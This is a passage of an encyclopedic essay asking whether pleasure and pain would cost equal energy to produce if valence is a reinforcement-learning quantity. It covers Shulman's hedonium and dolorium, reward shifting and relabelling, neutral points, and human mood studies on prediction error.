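# Computational theories of valence and the relative cost of pleasure and pain

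## The question, the kinds of cost and the basic mathematics

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A burnt hand and a bereavement both feel bad, though they have little else in common, and a warm bath and a solved puzzle both feel good. Here, "pleasure" means any positive valence and "pain" means any negative valence, including nausea, dread and boredom. Several theories identify valence with something that a machine could compute or a physicist could describe. The candidates are the reward that a learning agent accumulates, the error in its prediction of that reward, the speed at which its prediction errors shrink, its movement towards or away from a state it works to keep, and the symmetry of the experience. If any of these theories is right, an engineer could in principle build a mind to feel good or bad, and could ask what each would cost.

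### Hedonium and dolorium

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the comparison of pleasure and pain into a definite question about energy in his blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He wrote it with aggregative hedonistic utilitarians in mind, who judge a world by all the pleasure in it minus all the pain, whoever has it and whenever. For them the far future matters mainly because it could be so large. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. He multiplied its some 10¹³ stars by 10⁴² computing operations per second for each star, then divided by the 10¹⁷ operations per second that a human brain might perform. On this estimate, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes roughly 10³⁸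 lives. Counting only biological humans, his estimate was still 10²³ people.

Bostrom counted lives and assumed that they would be worth living, but a hedonistic utilitarian has no special reason to count lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* warns that maximising pleasure will probably differ from maximising happy lives, and Shulman's post shows how large the difference could be. He suggested that, with mature technology, someone could strip conscious software down to the features that produce the most pleasure, or the most pain, on a given amount of hardware. He used "hedonium" for computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware optimised to produce the most pain. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium*, Bostrom adopted the first term in his book *Superintelligence*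 (2014). Some writers prefer "utilitronium", which can also cover other things that a utilitarian might want to maximise, such as satisfied preferences.

Let H be the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, or per computation, and D the pain that dolorium yields per joule or per computation. If a civilisation spends a serious share of its energy on either, everything else that feels anything in the galaxy becomes a rounding error, and the estimate reduces to

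net pleasure ≈ H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium).

The total is then positive only if hedonium receives more than D/H times as much energy as dolorium. If H and D are equal, hedonium just needs to receive more energy than dolorium. If D is a hundred times H, a civilisation that gives 99 per cent of this energy to hedonium and 1 per cent to dolorium still produces a slightly negative total. Shulman expected H and D to be equal, and concluded that things look good for hedonistic utilitarians of this kind, because even weak benevolence could make the total positive. So could the selfish hedonism of agents who turn themselves, or copies of themselves, into hedonium.

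The amounts of energy are also uncertain. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on the post, argued that competition would favour beings that reproduce over beings that spend their time enjoying themselves. The same commenter expected dolorium to exist mostly where hedonium does, because only those who care about pleasure are worth threatening with pain. These arguments concern how much hedonium and dolorium anyone would make, while H and D cover only what each would yield.

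### The case for H = D

Shulman wrote that "by symmetry" his "default expectation" was H = D, and he gave two reasons. The first is that pleasure and pain make similar demands on a mind. If a state has to be accessible to conscious reflection and affect memory and decisions to count as pain, then a state has to do the same to count as pleasure, and those connections should take as much computation in both cases. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Brian Tomasik, 2015) cites a list of such similarities and some differences by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Pain draws attention to a part of the body, crowds out other thoughts, drives the sufferer away from its cause and teaches avoidance. Pleasure also crowds out other thoughts and often draws attention to a part of the body, but it draws a person closer to its cause and teaches repetition. Minsky took the similarities as a sign that the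 two use some of the same machinery.

Shulman's other consideration is that evolution explains why the worst human pains seem far stronger than the best human pleasures, so the difference is not good evidence that pain is easier to produce in quantity. A deadly injury ends an animal's chances to reproduce, whereas one sexual encounter adds very little to them, so natural selection would tend to make the injury hurt more than the encounter pleases. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, restated the point in terms of time: a few moments in a fire can end an animal's prospects, while starving takes weeks and no single meal matters as much per second. Hedonium and dolorium don't have to guide an organism's behaviour, and Shulman's original post describes their pleasure or pain as "set to maximum". It also doesn't matter whether the average animal has more things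 to avoid than to approach, since that affects how often animals feel pain, not how much of it hardware built to maximise pain could produce.

The evolutionary consideration removes a reason to believe that D is greater than H, but gives no reason to believe that they are equal. Natural selection may have made pain or pleasure more intense than the other, but that isn't evidence of how intense an engineer could make either. The argument for equality therefore rests on the similar demands of pleasure and pain, which cover only what surrounds the feeling. Suppose the links to memory, reflection and decision take 90 joules per unit for either one. The total still depends on the energy needed for the feeling itself, and Shulman offered no theory of what the feeling is. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused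 ethics*, objects that the post doesn't justify the premise "by symmetry". That is a little harsh, given the similar demands, but it is right about the central step. Shulman claimed equality only as a default, which should be dropped once someone has a specific account of how pleasure and pain arise. One commenter on the post suggested such an account, in which pleasure needs orderly, low-entropy states that are harder to create and maintain.

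Shulman also wrote that the symmetry seems to hold if one uses data such as the choices agents make and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) reasonably asks how such data could support H = D. Existing data about choices come from humans and other animals, whose pleasures and pains have the evolutionary skew that Shulman wants to discount. The remark makes better sense as advice to measure pleasure and pain in units based on choices or neurons, without moral weightings. Shulman did want to keep measurement separate from moral weighting. Someone can accept H = D and still care more about preventing dolorium than about making hedonium. Tomasik, for example, finds the two processes fairly symmetric as algorithms but gives moral priority to suffering.

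### What "equally cheap" can mean

Knutsson points out that H and D are rates, like miles per hour. They describe running cost, which is the energy or computation a finished system needs to produce one unit of valence. If one chip uses five joules to produce a unit of pleasure and another uses five joules to produce a unit of pain, their running costs are equal, even if the pleasure chip took a century longer to invent.

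The extra century is a design cost, which is the effort of finding, specifying and building a system that has the wanted valence. Shulman's claim leaves out design cost, including that of software, and Knutsson notes that hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create even if H and D were the same. Design cost matters less at larger scales because software is easy to copy. A civilisation filling a galaxy could spread a century of research over so many copies that each copy's share would be negligible, whereas a laboratory building a single mind would bear the whole of it. Design cost may also affect the likelihood of accidents, since a state that is easy to find on purpose is presumably easier to produce by mistake.

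Upkeep cost is the cost of keeping valence from drifting back to zero. A mind that tires of any song within an hour needs a new song every hour to stay delighted, but if it never gets used to toothache, nothing more has to be done to keep it miserable. Shulman and Bostrom describe boredom and tolerance as mechanisms that wear down human pleasures, and think that designers could weaken them in digital minds. Over a long enough run, the average number of joules per unit includes upkeep, so one could fold it into H and D. It deserves separate treatment because on some theories the drift is part of what valence is, so no designer could remove it.

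Finally, range is how far each pole extends. On a scale from −100 to +10, no pleasure could match the worst pains, even if a unit of pleasure took exactly as many resources to produce as a unit of pain. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could create pleasures as intense as the worst torments. They consider the objection that a feeling can't get more intense once it takes up all of a mind's attention, and reply that a larger mind might contain more of that feeling. Vinding's reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering draws on the view of some Epicureans that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, which would leave the scale with no positive side.

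Equal efficiency does not determine the range of intensity, because hardware that produces the greatest sum of pleasure need not produce intense pleasure. Knutsson observes that it might combine its units of pleasure into intense experiences or spread them across many mild ones. A utilitarian who considers only the total can be indifferent between the two. For anyone who doubts that any number of mild pleasures could make up for torture, range may matter more than H and D.

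### Reversing the sign

A sign-reversing map is a redesign that turns each positive valence in a system into an equal negative one, and vice versa, without changing the hardware or the amount of computation. If a theory of valence permits such a map at no extra cost, it supports equal running costs for pleasure and pain. This test makes the theories easier to compare. It is this reference's own and does not appear in this form in the works discussed here.

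Applying the map to the best possible hedonium, which yields H units of pleasure per joule, gives something that yields H units of pain per joule. D is by definition the highest rate that anything can achieve for pain, so D must be at least H. Applying the map to the best possible dolorium shows in the same way that H must be at least D, so H = D. The argument needs both directions. If a redesign could turn any pleasure into an equal pain, but no pain into an equal pleasure, it would show only that D is at least H, meaning that the most efficient pain needs no more energy per unit than the most efficient pleasure.

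We can conclude less from the map about the other costs. If it works at every level of valence, the ranges are equal. Design costs can then differ by no more than the work of finding and applying the map, since anyone who has designed a system for one pole can use the map to get a system for the other. Upkeep costs match only if the map mirrors the system's whole course over time, so that the reversed mind gets used to its pains as fast as the original got used to its pleasures. The lack of a map would not prove that H and D differ, because two unrelated mechanisms might happen to cost the same. The word "equal" in the definition only has meaning if there is a neutral point and a common unit for pleasure and pain, and Knutsson doubts that anyone has supplied them.

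Tomasik came close to the idea in an imagined dialogue. A defender of symmetry says that one can get most components of happiness by "flipping the sign" of the matching component of suffering. The opponent answers that stress hormones and the bodily changes of pain have no obvious mirror image, and that avoiding may be a different kind of impulse from seeking. The defender replies that bodily changes aren't most of what makes suffering bad, and that "make it stop" looks like a fair mirror of "make it continue". They disagree about which components make up the valence and which only accompany it. We need a theory of valence to settle that before we can tell whether the sign of the components that make up valence can be flipped.

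### Reward, value estimate and prediction error

The first theories covered below take their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical signal. Daswani and Leike (2015) define these terms compactly in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward, r, which may be negative. Its goal is the largest possible total of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. With γ = ½, an endless run of rewards of 1, starting now, is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

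The agent usually does not know what rewards lie ahead. It keeps a value estimate, V, for each situation, which is its own prediction of the total discounted reward still to come from there. When it moves from an old situation to a new one and collects a reward on the way, it can check the old prediction against a better-informed one:

reward prediction error = r + γ × V(new) − V(old).

The error is positive when things are going better than the agent predicted and negative when they are going worse. Engineers also call it the temporal-difference error. In the simplest method in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, the agent learns by adding a fraction of the error to its old estimate.

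In this example, an agent walks from a hall into a kitchen, where it eats, gets a reward of 8 and finishes the run. Entering the kitchen brings no reward in itself. γ is ½, both estimates start at zero, and the agent corrects each estimate by the full error. On the fourth run the kitchen is empty.

| Run | V(hall) at start | V(kitchen) at start | Error on entering the kitchen | Reward in the kitchen | Error in the kitchen |
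|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

On the first run, the food is a complete surprise. On the second, the agent predicts the food when it reaches the kitchen, so the prediction error comes one step earlier and is half as large: 0 + ½ × 8 − 0 = 4. On the third, the agent gets the same reward of 8 but has no prediction error, because it expected everything that happened. The third meal is therefore as good as the first if valence is reward, but has no valence if valence is prediction error.

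Both would first have to assume that the agent feels anything, and this one could be written in a few lines of code. Whether any artificial system is conscious is a separate question. Daswani and Leike explicitly set it aside, and Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious. The theories in the following sections are also treated conditionally, to work out what pleasure and pain would each cost if valence is a certain quantity in minds that do have experiences.

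If the reward of 8 in the kitchen example is replaced with −8, every non-zero number in the columns after the run column changes sign, but an agent that only predicts performs the same additions and multiplications as before. An agent that also chooses its actions will behave differently, since it will walk to a kitchen worth 8 and stay out of one worth −8. The textbook chapter gives a more everyday example, in which a commuter keeps revising a forecast of the drive home. The rewards there are the minutes that pass, written as positive numbers, and a footnote adds that they would have to be negative for a driver trying to shorten the trip.

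## Valence as the reward number

The simplest computational theory identifies valence with r, the number that a learning agent receives as its reward at each step. A positive reward is a pleasure, a negative reward is a pain, and a reward of 8 feels twice as good as a reward of 4. If this is right, pleasure and pain differ only in sign. An engineer can replace a stream of 8s with a stream of −8s without using more resources, so a sign-reversing map exists and H equals D. The ranges also match, except that a standard eight-bit signed integer runs from −128 to 127, so on a literal reading pain in such a machine could go one unit further than pleasure.

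### The case for reward

Reward already performs many of the functions that people ascribe to pleasure and pain. An animal choosing between eating and hiding needs a common scale to compare them, and it needs to learn from the outcome. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, calls valence the brain's "currency" of value. He expects the size of an animal's reward for an event to roughly match how much the event matters to the animal's evolutionary fitness. A single currency would also explain why experiences as different as taking a warm bath and solving a puzzle have something in common.

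Tomasik ties pleasure to the reward rather than the reward prediction error. Bursts of dopamine closely track the prediction error, and after training they occur when a cue signals food, not when the animal eats it. But he argues that we know from our own experience that most of the pleasure comes from eating. This favours the view that the agent in the kitchen example enjoys its third meal as much as its first.

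Tomasik doesn't fully accept the simple theory that valence is the reward number. He suggests that reward numbers may trigger liking once they become conscious, and he guesses that we would care less about the liking process if it ran in isolation. But he gives even present-day learning programs a very small amount of moral weight, so the sign of their rewards could matter in practice. Programmers vary in their choice of sign. In some maze problems, the agent gets a positive number at the goal and zero everywhere else. In another maze, a simulated mouse gets 1 at the goal, loses 1 whenever it runs into a wall and loses 0.1 on every other move. An agent that balances a pole on a cart gets 0 until the pole falls, and then −1. Read literally, the theory implies that the pole balancer can suffer but never enjoy anything, and that the agent in the first kind of maze can't suffer. Tomasik proposes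 that researchers replace punishments with rewards, as some trainers of dogs and horses do, but then explains why changing the numbers might achieve nothing.

### Adding a constant

Suppose the pole balancer's run lasts exactly 100 steps, and a programmer adds 5 to every reward. A run in which the pole falls once now earns 499 instead of −1, and a perfect run earns 500 instead of 0. Every reward is now positive, but the perfect run is still better by 1, so the best way to act doesn't change. Adding a constant c to every reward over T steps adds Tc to the total for every course of action. In an endless run with discount factor γ, it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every course of action.

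Tomasik finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on such a change. Computer memory contains no minus signs, only patterns of 0s and 1s. He quotes lecture notes by Lenhart Schubert, who taught a course on machines and consciousness. Schubert wrote that if the shift made no difference to behaviour, an injured robot would still yell for help, so "the pain would not have been banished after all". Daswani and Leike use the same invariance to reject reward in favour of prediction error.

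The philosopher David Pearce has proposed something that looks very like Schubert's shift. He envisions minds that run on "gradients of well-being", in which every experience is positive, but some more intensely than others. The mathematics seems to support his proposal, because an agent whose rewards run from 1 to 101 can in principle learn to act exactly as it would with rewards from −50 to 50. Pearce's supporters can take this identical behaviour as a sign that the pain was never needed, whereas Schubert takes it as a sign that the pain is still there.

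The effect of shifting the numbers depends on what else changes with them. If Schubert's robot is to behave exactly as before, whatever treated −40 as an emergency must now treat 11 as one. The new number still interrupts the robot's other activities and sets off the yelling, so it is unlikely to be a mild pleasure. Pearce could reply that he wants to change those reactions as well, so that someone who touches a hot stove pulls away without distress. That would be a real redesign, and we can't work out from the reward theory how much computation it would take. Shifting the numbers alone takes one addition per step, or no extra computation if the programmer writes in the new numbers from the start. On the literal theory, this would be enough to turn any suffering agent into a blissful one. It is easier to believe that the literal theory is wrong than that bliss takes so little computation.

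### When a shift changes behaviour

The invariance has exceptions, which could help locate a real zero. Tomasik mentions a robot that displays its last reward to a roboticist, who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. The robot sees the smile or frown, so the reward's sign affects what it experiences next. He considers such cases rare. Agents that can end their task are a much more common exception.

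Suppose an agent is three steps from an exit, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. If it leaves, its discounted rewards total −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and it receives no reward after the exit. If it stays forever, they total −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The table shows how these totals change when a programmer adds 2 to the rewards inside, and then to the rewards after the exit as well.

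| Reward per step inside | Reward per step after the exit | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2.71 | −10 | Leave |
| 1 | 0 | 2.71 | 10 | Stay |
| 1 | 2 | 17.29 | 10 | Leave |

In the second row, the agent stays because small positive rewards are better than none. In the third row, leaving brings 2.71 for the walk to the exit and 0.729 × 20 = 14.58 for everything after it. The gap between leaving and staying is 7.29, as it was at the start.

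So a uniform shift is harmless, but the second row doesn't show one. This is easy to miss because programmers rarely write down rewards for the time after a task ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook convention, in which a final state leads back to itself forever with a reward of 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how the problem arises when engineers learn a scoring function from human preferences and then use it as a reward. The preferences leave an added constant undetermined, and if tasks vary in length, that constant can make finishing desirable or undesirable.

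Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, note that nobody should ever quit a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and everybody should immediately quit one that always pays between −1 and 0. The sign matters here only because the player is comparing the machine with walking away, which pays 0. The agent in the table leaves whenever the reward for each step after the exit, e, is greater than the reward for each step inside, x. In the third row it gives up a reward of 1 for a reward of 2, even though both are positive.

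Even shifting every reward by the same amount can change how an agent learns, because value estimates usually start near zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 2 to every reward raises all the true values by 20. The agent then behaves as if it had kept the old rewards and started with estimates of −20. Whatever it tries first turns out better than predicted, so it tends to stick with that. Subtracting 2 has the same effect as starting at +20, so everything the agent tries turns out worse than predicted and it moves on to whatever it hasn't tried yet.

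Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) applied this in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, with no reward until it arrived. A negative shift helped it learn much faster, and it did better than an agent using a standard method that encourages visits to rarely seen places. The literal theory implies that the exploring agent is in pain and that an agent that keeps to its habits feels pleasure.

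That could be taken as evidence that the sign means something after all, but a programmer can cancel the effect by shifting the starting estimates too. If every reward rises by 2 and every estimate by 20, each prediction error is the same as before:

(r + 2) + 0.9 × (V(new) + 20) − (V(old) + 20) = r + 0.9 × V(new) − V(old).

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour stays identical only if the agent's rule for choosing ignores a constant added to the value of every action. Always choosing the action with the highest estimated value meets this condition, even with occasional random choices. The paper also warns against assuming without qualification that the equivalence holds for neural networks, although Sun and colleagues argue that it extends to them. So some agents do respond to the absolute level of their reward numbers, but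 the level at which their behaviour changes depends on how someone happened to program them.

### Relabelling and reversal

The shift raises the question of where zero lies. Changing the sign also raises the question of which direction counts as good, and to answer it we need to distinguish reversal from relabelling.

Reversal negates every reward but leaves the agent maximising, so it now avoids the kitchen, which is worth −8. Relabelling negates every reward and every value estimate, and also replaces "maximise" with "minimise". The kitchen is again worth −8, but this agent seeks the lowest value, so it goes in and eats as the original did. Its prediction errors are the negatives of the original errors, so each correction keeps its estimates equal to the negatives of the original estimates, and the relabelled agent always acts as the original does.

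Alexander and Hutter pair each agent with a "dual" that acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Each environment also has a dual, which gives the opposite rewards. When the dual agent interacts with the dual environment, observations and actions occur with the same probabilities as in the original pair, and the expected total reward is negated. Alexander and Hutter call it a convention that rewards are positive and punishments negative, and say that reinforcement learning in a "pessimistic parallel universe" with the opposite convention would be no less valid.

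Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a pleasure because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The relabelled agent's −8 comes from food and makes it return for more, just as the original agent's +8 does. If the original agent feels pleasure, a functionalist should therefore say that the relabelled one does too. Anyone who disagrees would have to think that the numeral determines the feeling regardless of what it does. Someone who ties feelings to physical make-up might find a difference between the two agents, but it would come from the circuits rather than the minus sign, since engineers can store −8 in any pattern of charges they like.

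A functionalist can therefore repair the theory by saying that higher valence lies in the direction the agent works towards, whatever sign the programmer gives it. This handles relabelling but not the shift, because an agent working to get from −3 to −1 and one working to get from 1 to 3 are moving in the same direction. We can't tell from the repaired theory whether either agent has reached pleasure.

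Relabelling changes no feelings on this view, so it can't be the sign-reversing map that would make pleasure and pain take equal resources to run. It does remove one possible difference in energy use. In the usual binary code with eight bits, 8 has one 1 and −8 has five. If a chip used more energy to store 1s, negative rewards would take more energy, but a designer could relabel the rewards to produce the same pain with positive numbers.

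Reversal can serve as the map, since it changes the direction of the reward relative to what the agent works towards and needs no extra computation. It is also very easy to specify. Alexander and Hutter describe a programming language in which every program for an environment begins with the keyword POS or NEG. Swapping the keyword turns any environment into its dual without changing the program's length. If valence is reward, changing that one word would turn a delightful environment for a given agent into a terrible one. The two would therefore take nearly the same effort to design, and someone could very easily make the swap by mistake.

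### Looking for a real zero

A reversal has to reflect the scale around its neutral point. If neutral is 0, the opposite of a reward of 3 is −3, but if neutral is 2, the opposite is 1. If there were no fact about where neutral lies, we could use the theory to rank one experience above another but not to determine whether either felt good. H and D would then be undefined, so they couldn't be equal.

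One candidate for the neutral point is the reward level at which an agent is indifferent to being switched off. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on a real computer, and a version that already knows its environment. They define death as receiving no more observations and taking no more actions, and prove that these agents value death exactly as they would value an endless state with a reward of 0. If no reward is negative, the agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. The programmer doesn't have to specify this zero, because a sum of no rewards is zero. It also stays fixed when a constant is added to all the other rewards, as a real neutral point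 should.

Tomasik isn't convinced by this proposal because it gives a lot of weight to whether an agent's lifetime is fixed, and he thinks he would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he would die. Simple agents also have no concept of death. The point about fixed lifetimes isn't decisive, since we can ask whether an agent would switch itself off if it could. The harder problem, from one of his footnotes, is that an agent can't learn from its own death, so its behaviour depends on the value its programmer assigned to death. Suppose an agent gets 1 at every step for ever, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If its programmer set the value of death at 15, the agent will switch itself off even though its life is pleasant on this theory.

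The agent's choice about the switch also depends on its whole future, not just the present moment. If it gets −5 now, 10 at the next step and nothing after that, its future is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so it will choose to stay on through a painful step. To find the zero for a single moment, we would have to ask whether the agent would rather repeat that moment forever or be switched off.

If this zero is real, negating every reward around it leaves the running cost unchanged. Pain has one additional cost, because an agent in pain will switch itself off if it can. In the exit example, the agent leaves after three steps at −1 per step but stays indefinitely at +1. Anyone building dolorium from such agents would have to block the exit, but this is mostly a matter of design, so it would add little to the cost per unit across many copies.

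Another candidate is the agent's average reward, which measures the opportunity cost of its time. If the agent averages 5 per step, a step that brings 3 leaves it 2 worse off than usual. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that estimate their average reward and subtract it from each reward they get. In one example, an agent moves around a loop of three states and gets 3 on one move and 0 on the other two. The average is 1, so the centred rewards are 2, −1 and −1. Adding a constant to every reward changes the average by the same amount, so the centred rewards stay the same. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift, while methods with centring are unaffected. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also reports gains from centring on simulated control tasks. Engineers therefore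 have good reasons to use the average as zero, and these reasons don't depend on any view about feelings.

If valence is reward minus average reward, the amounts above and below the average cancel out over a long life, so no steady life is either pleasant or painful. Suppose an agent's rewards jump from 0 to 5 and stay there, and at each step it moves its estimate of the average a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Its valence is 5, then 4.5, then 4.05, fading towards zero as the total approaches 50. A drop from 0 to −5 produces a total of −50. Pleasure and pain take equal resources to run, but both are hard to sustain, since a designer has to keep changing the rewards or resetting the average. The theory also implies that constant agony eventually becomes neutral, which is hard to reconcile with chronic pain.

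The average can also explain how fast an animal acts. Suppose an agent has to pull a stiff lever to get back to its normal life, which brings ρ units of reward per second. Pulling the lever in T seconds takes 1/T units of effort and forgoes ρT units of reward. The sum of the two is smallest at T = 1/√ρ, which is one second if ρ is 1 and half a second if ρ is 4. If ρ is zero or less, the agent has no reason to hurry. If time at the lever is neutral, as this calculation assumes, haste is a sign that the agent's normal life is good. But if time at the lever and time afterwards both brought 10 more units of reward per second, the agent would pull at the same speed. Like the choice to leave through the exit, its speed depends on the difference between two situations, so it can't provide the zero needed to compare H with D.

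Tomasik finds it more plausible that pain is what an agent avoids and pleasure is what it seeks. He borrows Schubert's example of an agent that would injure itself if it were rewarded for repairing its injuries, and would look for danger if it were rewarded for escaping it. The example shows that injury has to be worse than health, but this is also true in a mind that runs on Pearce's gradients. Tomasik admits that seeking one thing is often the same as avoiding another, and asks whether the pole balancer is seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

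Brains may physically separate reward from punishment. Tomasik cites a 2002 model by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, in which dopamine and serotonin act as opponents. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so a brain presumably needs a different signal for outcomes that are much worse than expected. A machine with separate channels for reward and punishment would have a neutral point when both were quiet, which renumbering could not move. The simple argument that pleasure and pain require equal resources would not apply to this machine, because turning one into the other would take more than changing a sign, and the two channels might use different amounts of energy.

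## Valence as reward prediction error

Reward prediction error has its own neutral point because it is zero when an outcome is exactly as good as the agent predicted. If an agent gets a reward of 8, its error is 3 if it expected 5 and −3 if it expected 11. Identifying valence with this error avoids much of the reward theory's trouble locating zero, but it means that pleasure and pain both fade as the agent learns what to expect.

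### Payout, good news, luck and pessimism

Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness at each step as its reward prediction error. They call the reward itself "pleasure" and distinguish it from happiness. The pure error theory therefore goes further than they do, since it equates valence with the error alone. It is still worth examining because it has clear consequences for the relative cost of pleasure and pain.

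They divide the error into two parts. Payout is the difference between the reward and the reward the agent expected at that step. Good news is the change in the agent's forecast of later rewards. In their example, Mary is on a flight when she gets a free drink and hears that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1 more than she expected, the news lowers her forecast by 100, and the discount factor is 0.9, then her error is 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. The error can stay negative even while rewards rise steadily, as when another of their characters, Alice, gets more and more pleasure from the injections in a drug trial but takes this as evidence that she is getting the harmful drug and not the placebo.

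A positive prediction error, whether from a payout or from good news, can come from luck or from pessimism, which here means expecting less than the true average. Suppose a player wins as many pounds as a die shows. The true average is 3.5, but the player thinks the die is biased and expects 2. If the die lands on 6, the error is 4, of which 2.5 is luck and 1.5 is pessimism. Luck averages out over many rolls, so only pessimism can keep the average error above zero.

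Adding a constant to every reward can turn a negative reward into a positive one, but it can't permanently change the sign of the error. A positive constant raises the errors at first, but they return to their old values once the agent's value estimates have risen to match. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 eventually multiplies every error by 1,000. Daswani and Leike therefore accept that we can't use the size of the errors to tell which of two agents is happier, though we can use the sign to tell whether each is happy. Rescaling multiplies H and D by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

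### Evidence from people

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, the participants moved a cursor to rate their current happiness. They finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness fell from 60 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, though the drop could be due to chance.

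Recent events predicted the ratings much better than total winnings did. The model uses a weighted sum of the sure amounts a person chose, the expected values of the gambles they chose and the prediction errors from those gambles' outcomes. An event's influence falls to 61 per cent of its previous size with each further trial, so £1 won five trials ago has about 8 per cent of the effect of £1 won just now. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a 30-choice version on their phones for points.

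For the phone data, Daswani and Leike quote weights of 0.52 for sure amounts, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. With these weights, a person who gets 0 from a gamble ends up 0.45 less happy if the other possible outcome was winning 2 (0.35 × 1 − 0.8 × 1), but 0.45 happier if it was losing 2.

The evidence is less clear on whether prediction errors explain happiness better than rewards do. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on 17,658 of the phone players, leaving out those whose ratings never changed. Its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, against 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model that used only rewards. They call the result inconclusive, explaining that subtracting the expected reward made little difference because the average trial was worth 5.5 points, while players could win or lose up to 220 on a single trial.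 Their model was also at a disadvantage because it had no weights fitted to human data. It reached 0.60 when they made losses count 1.7 times as much as gains. In one of Rutledge's laboratory experiments, which hid half of the gamble outcomes, a model with errors did explain the ratings slightly better than one with rewards.

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the 2014 study in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), and FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists theirs as successful. The pattern may extend beyond money. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people's happiness after talking to a chatbot depended on how the sentiment of their own messages compared with the sentiment they had expected.

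Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated surprise about winning from surprise about the amount. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, but participants had to learn from experience which car usually won. Prizes varied at random, so participants could learn nothing about future races from their size. Participants took the prizes into account when they chose, but their happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, and hardly at all on how the amount compared with its expected value. Blain and Rutledge think happiness depends on whichever errors help people learn, and they expect amounts to matter in tasks where people have to learn about amounts. A supporter of the error theory could accept this and say that valence is the error people learn from.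 That would imply that a jackpot feels no better than a £1 prize won at the same odds if the winner learns nothing from either amount, which is hard to believe outside a game played for points.

In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), 101 people chose between two pictures, saw the payoff from each and regularly rated how they felt. If feelings depend only on prediction error, expecting a dollar more should lower the rating by as much as receiving a dollar more raises it. Parr and colleagues found that the ratings were fitted better by a model that combined separate contributions from reward, prediction error and the comparison with what the other picture would have paid than by prediction error alone.

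Other recent results conflict. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on a lottery, a quiz and a puzzle task, and the best-performing model had no term for expected value. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again found that prediction errors had more weight than expected values in all four groups of gamblers. Carrillo and colleagues also showed with simulated data that their method couldn't reliably detect a difference in weight between good and bad outcomes. Mood ratings of this kind are therefore weak evidence on whether bad surprises affect people more than good ones.

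Surprises affect how happy people say they are, but the evidence doesn't show that valence consists only of surprise. The tasks involved points, small sums of money and right or wrong answers, and none caused physical pain.

### Keeping an agent surprised

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 every day, starts out predicting 0, and corrects a tenth of its error each day. The valence fades to zero although the reward continues, just as when reward is measured against its average. The errors in predicting each day's reward add up to 10/0.1 = 100, or to −100 if the reward is −10.

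Each correction equals the learning rate times the error, so the sum of the errors equals the change in the estimate divided by the learning rate. Such an agent has no net pleasure or pain if its estimate ends where it began, whatever happened in between. Slower learning makes the feeling last longer. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap of 10 produces a total error of 1,000 units, compared with 100 at a rate of 0.1.

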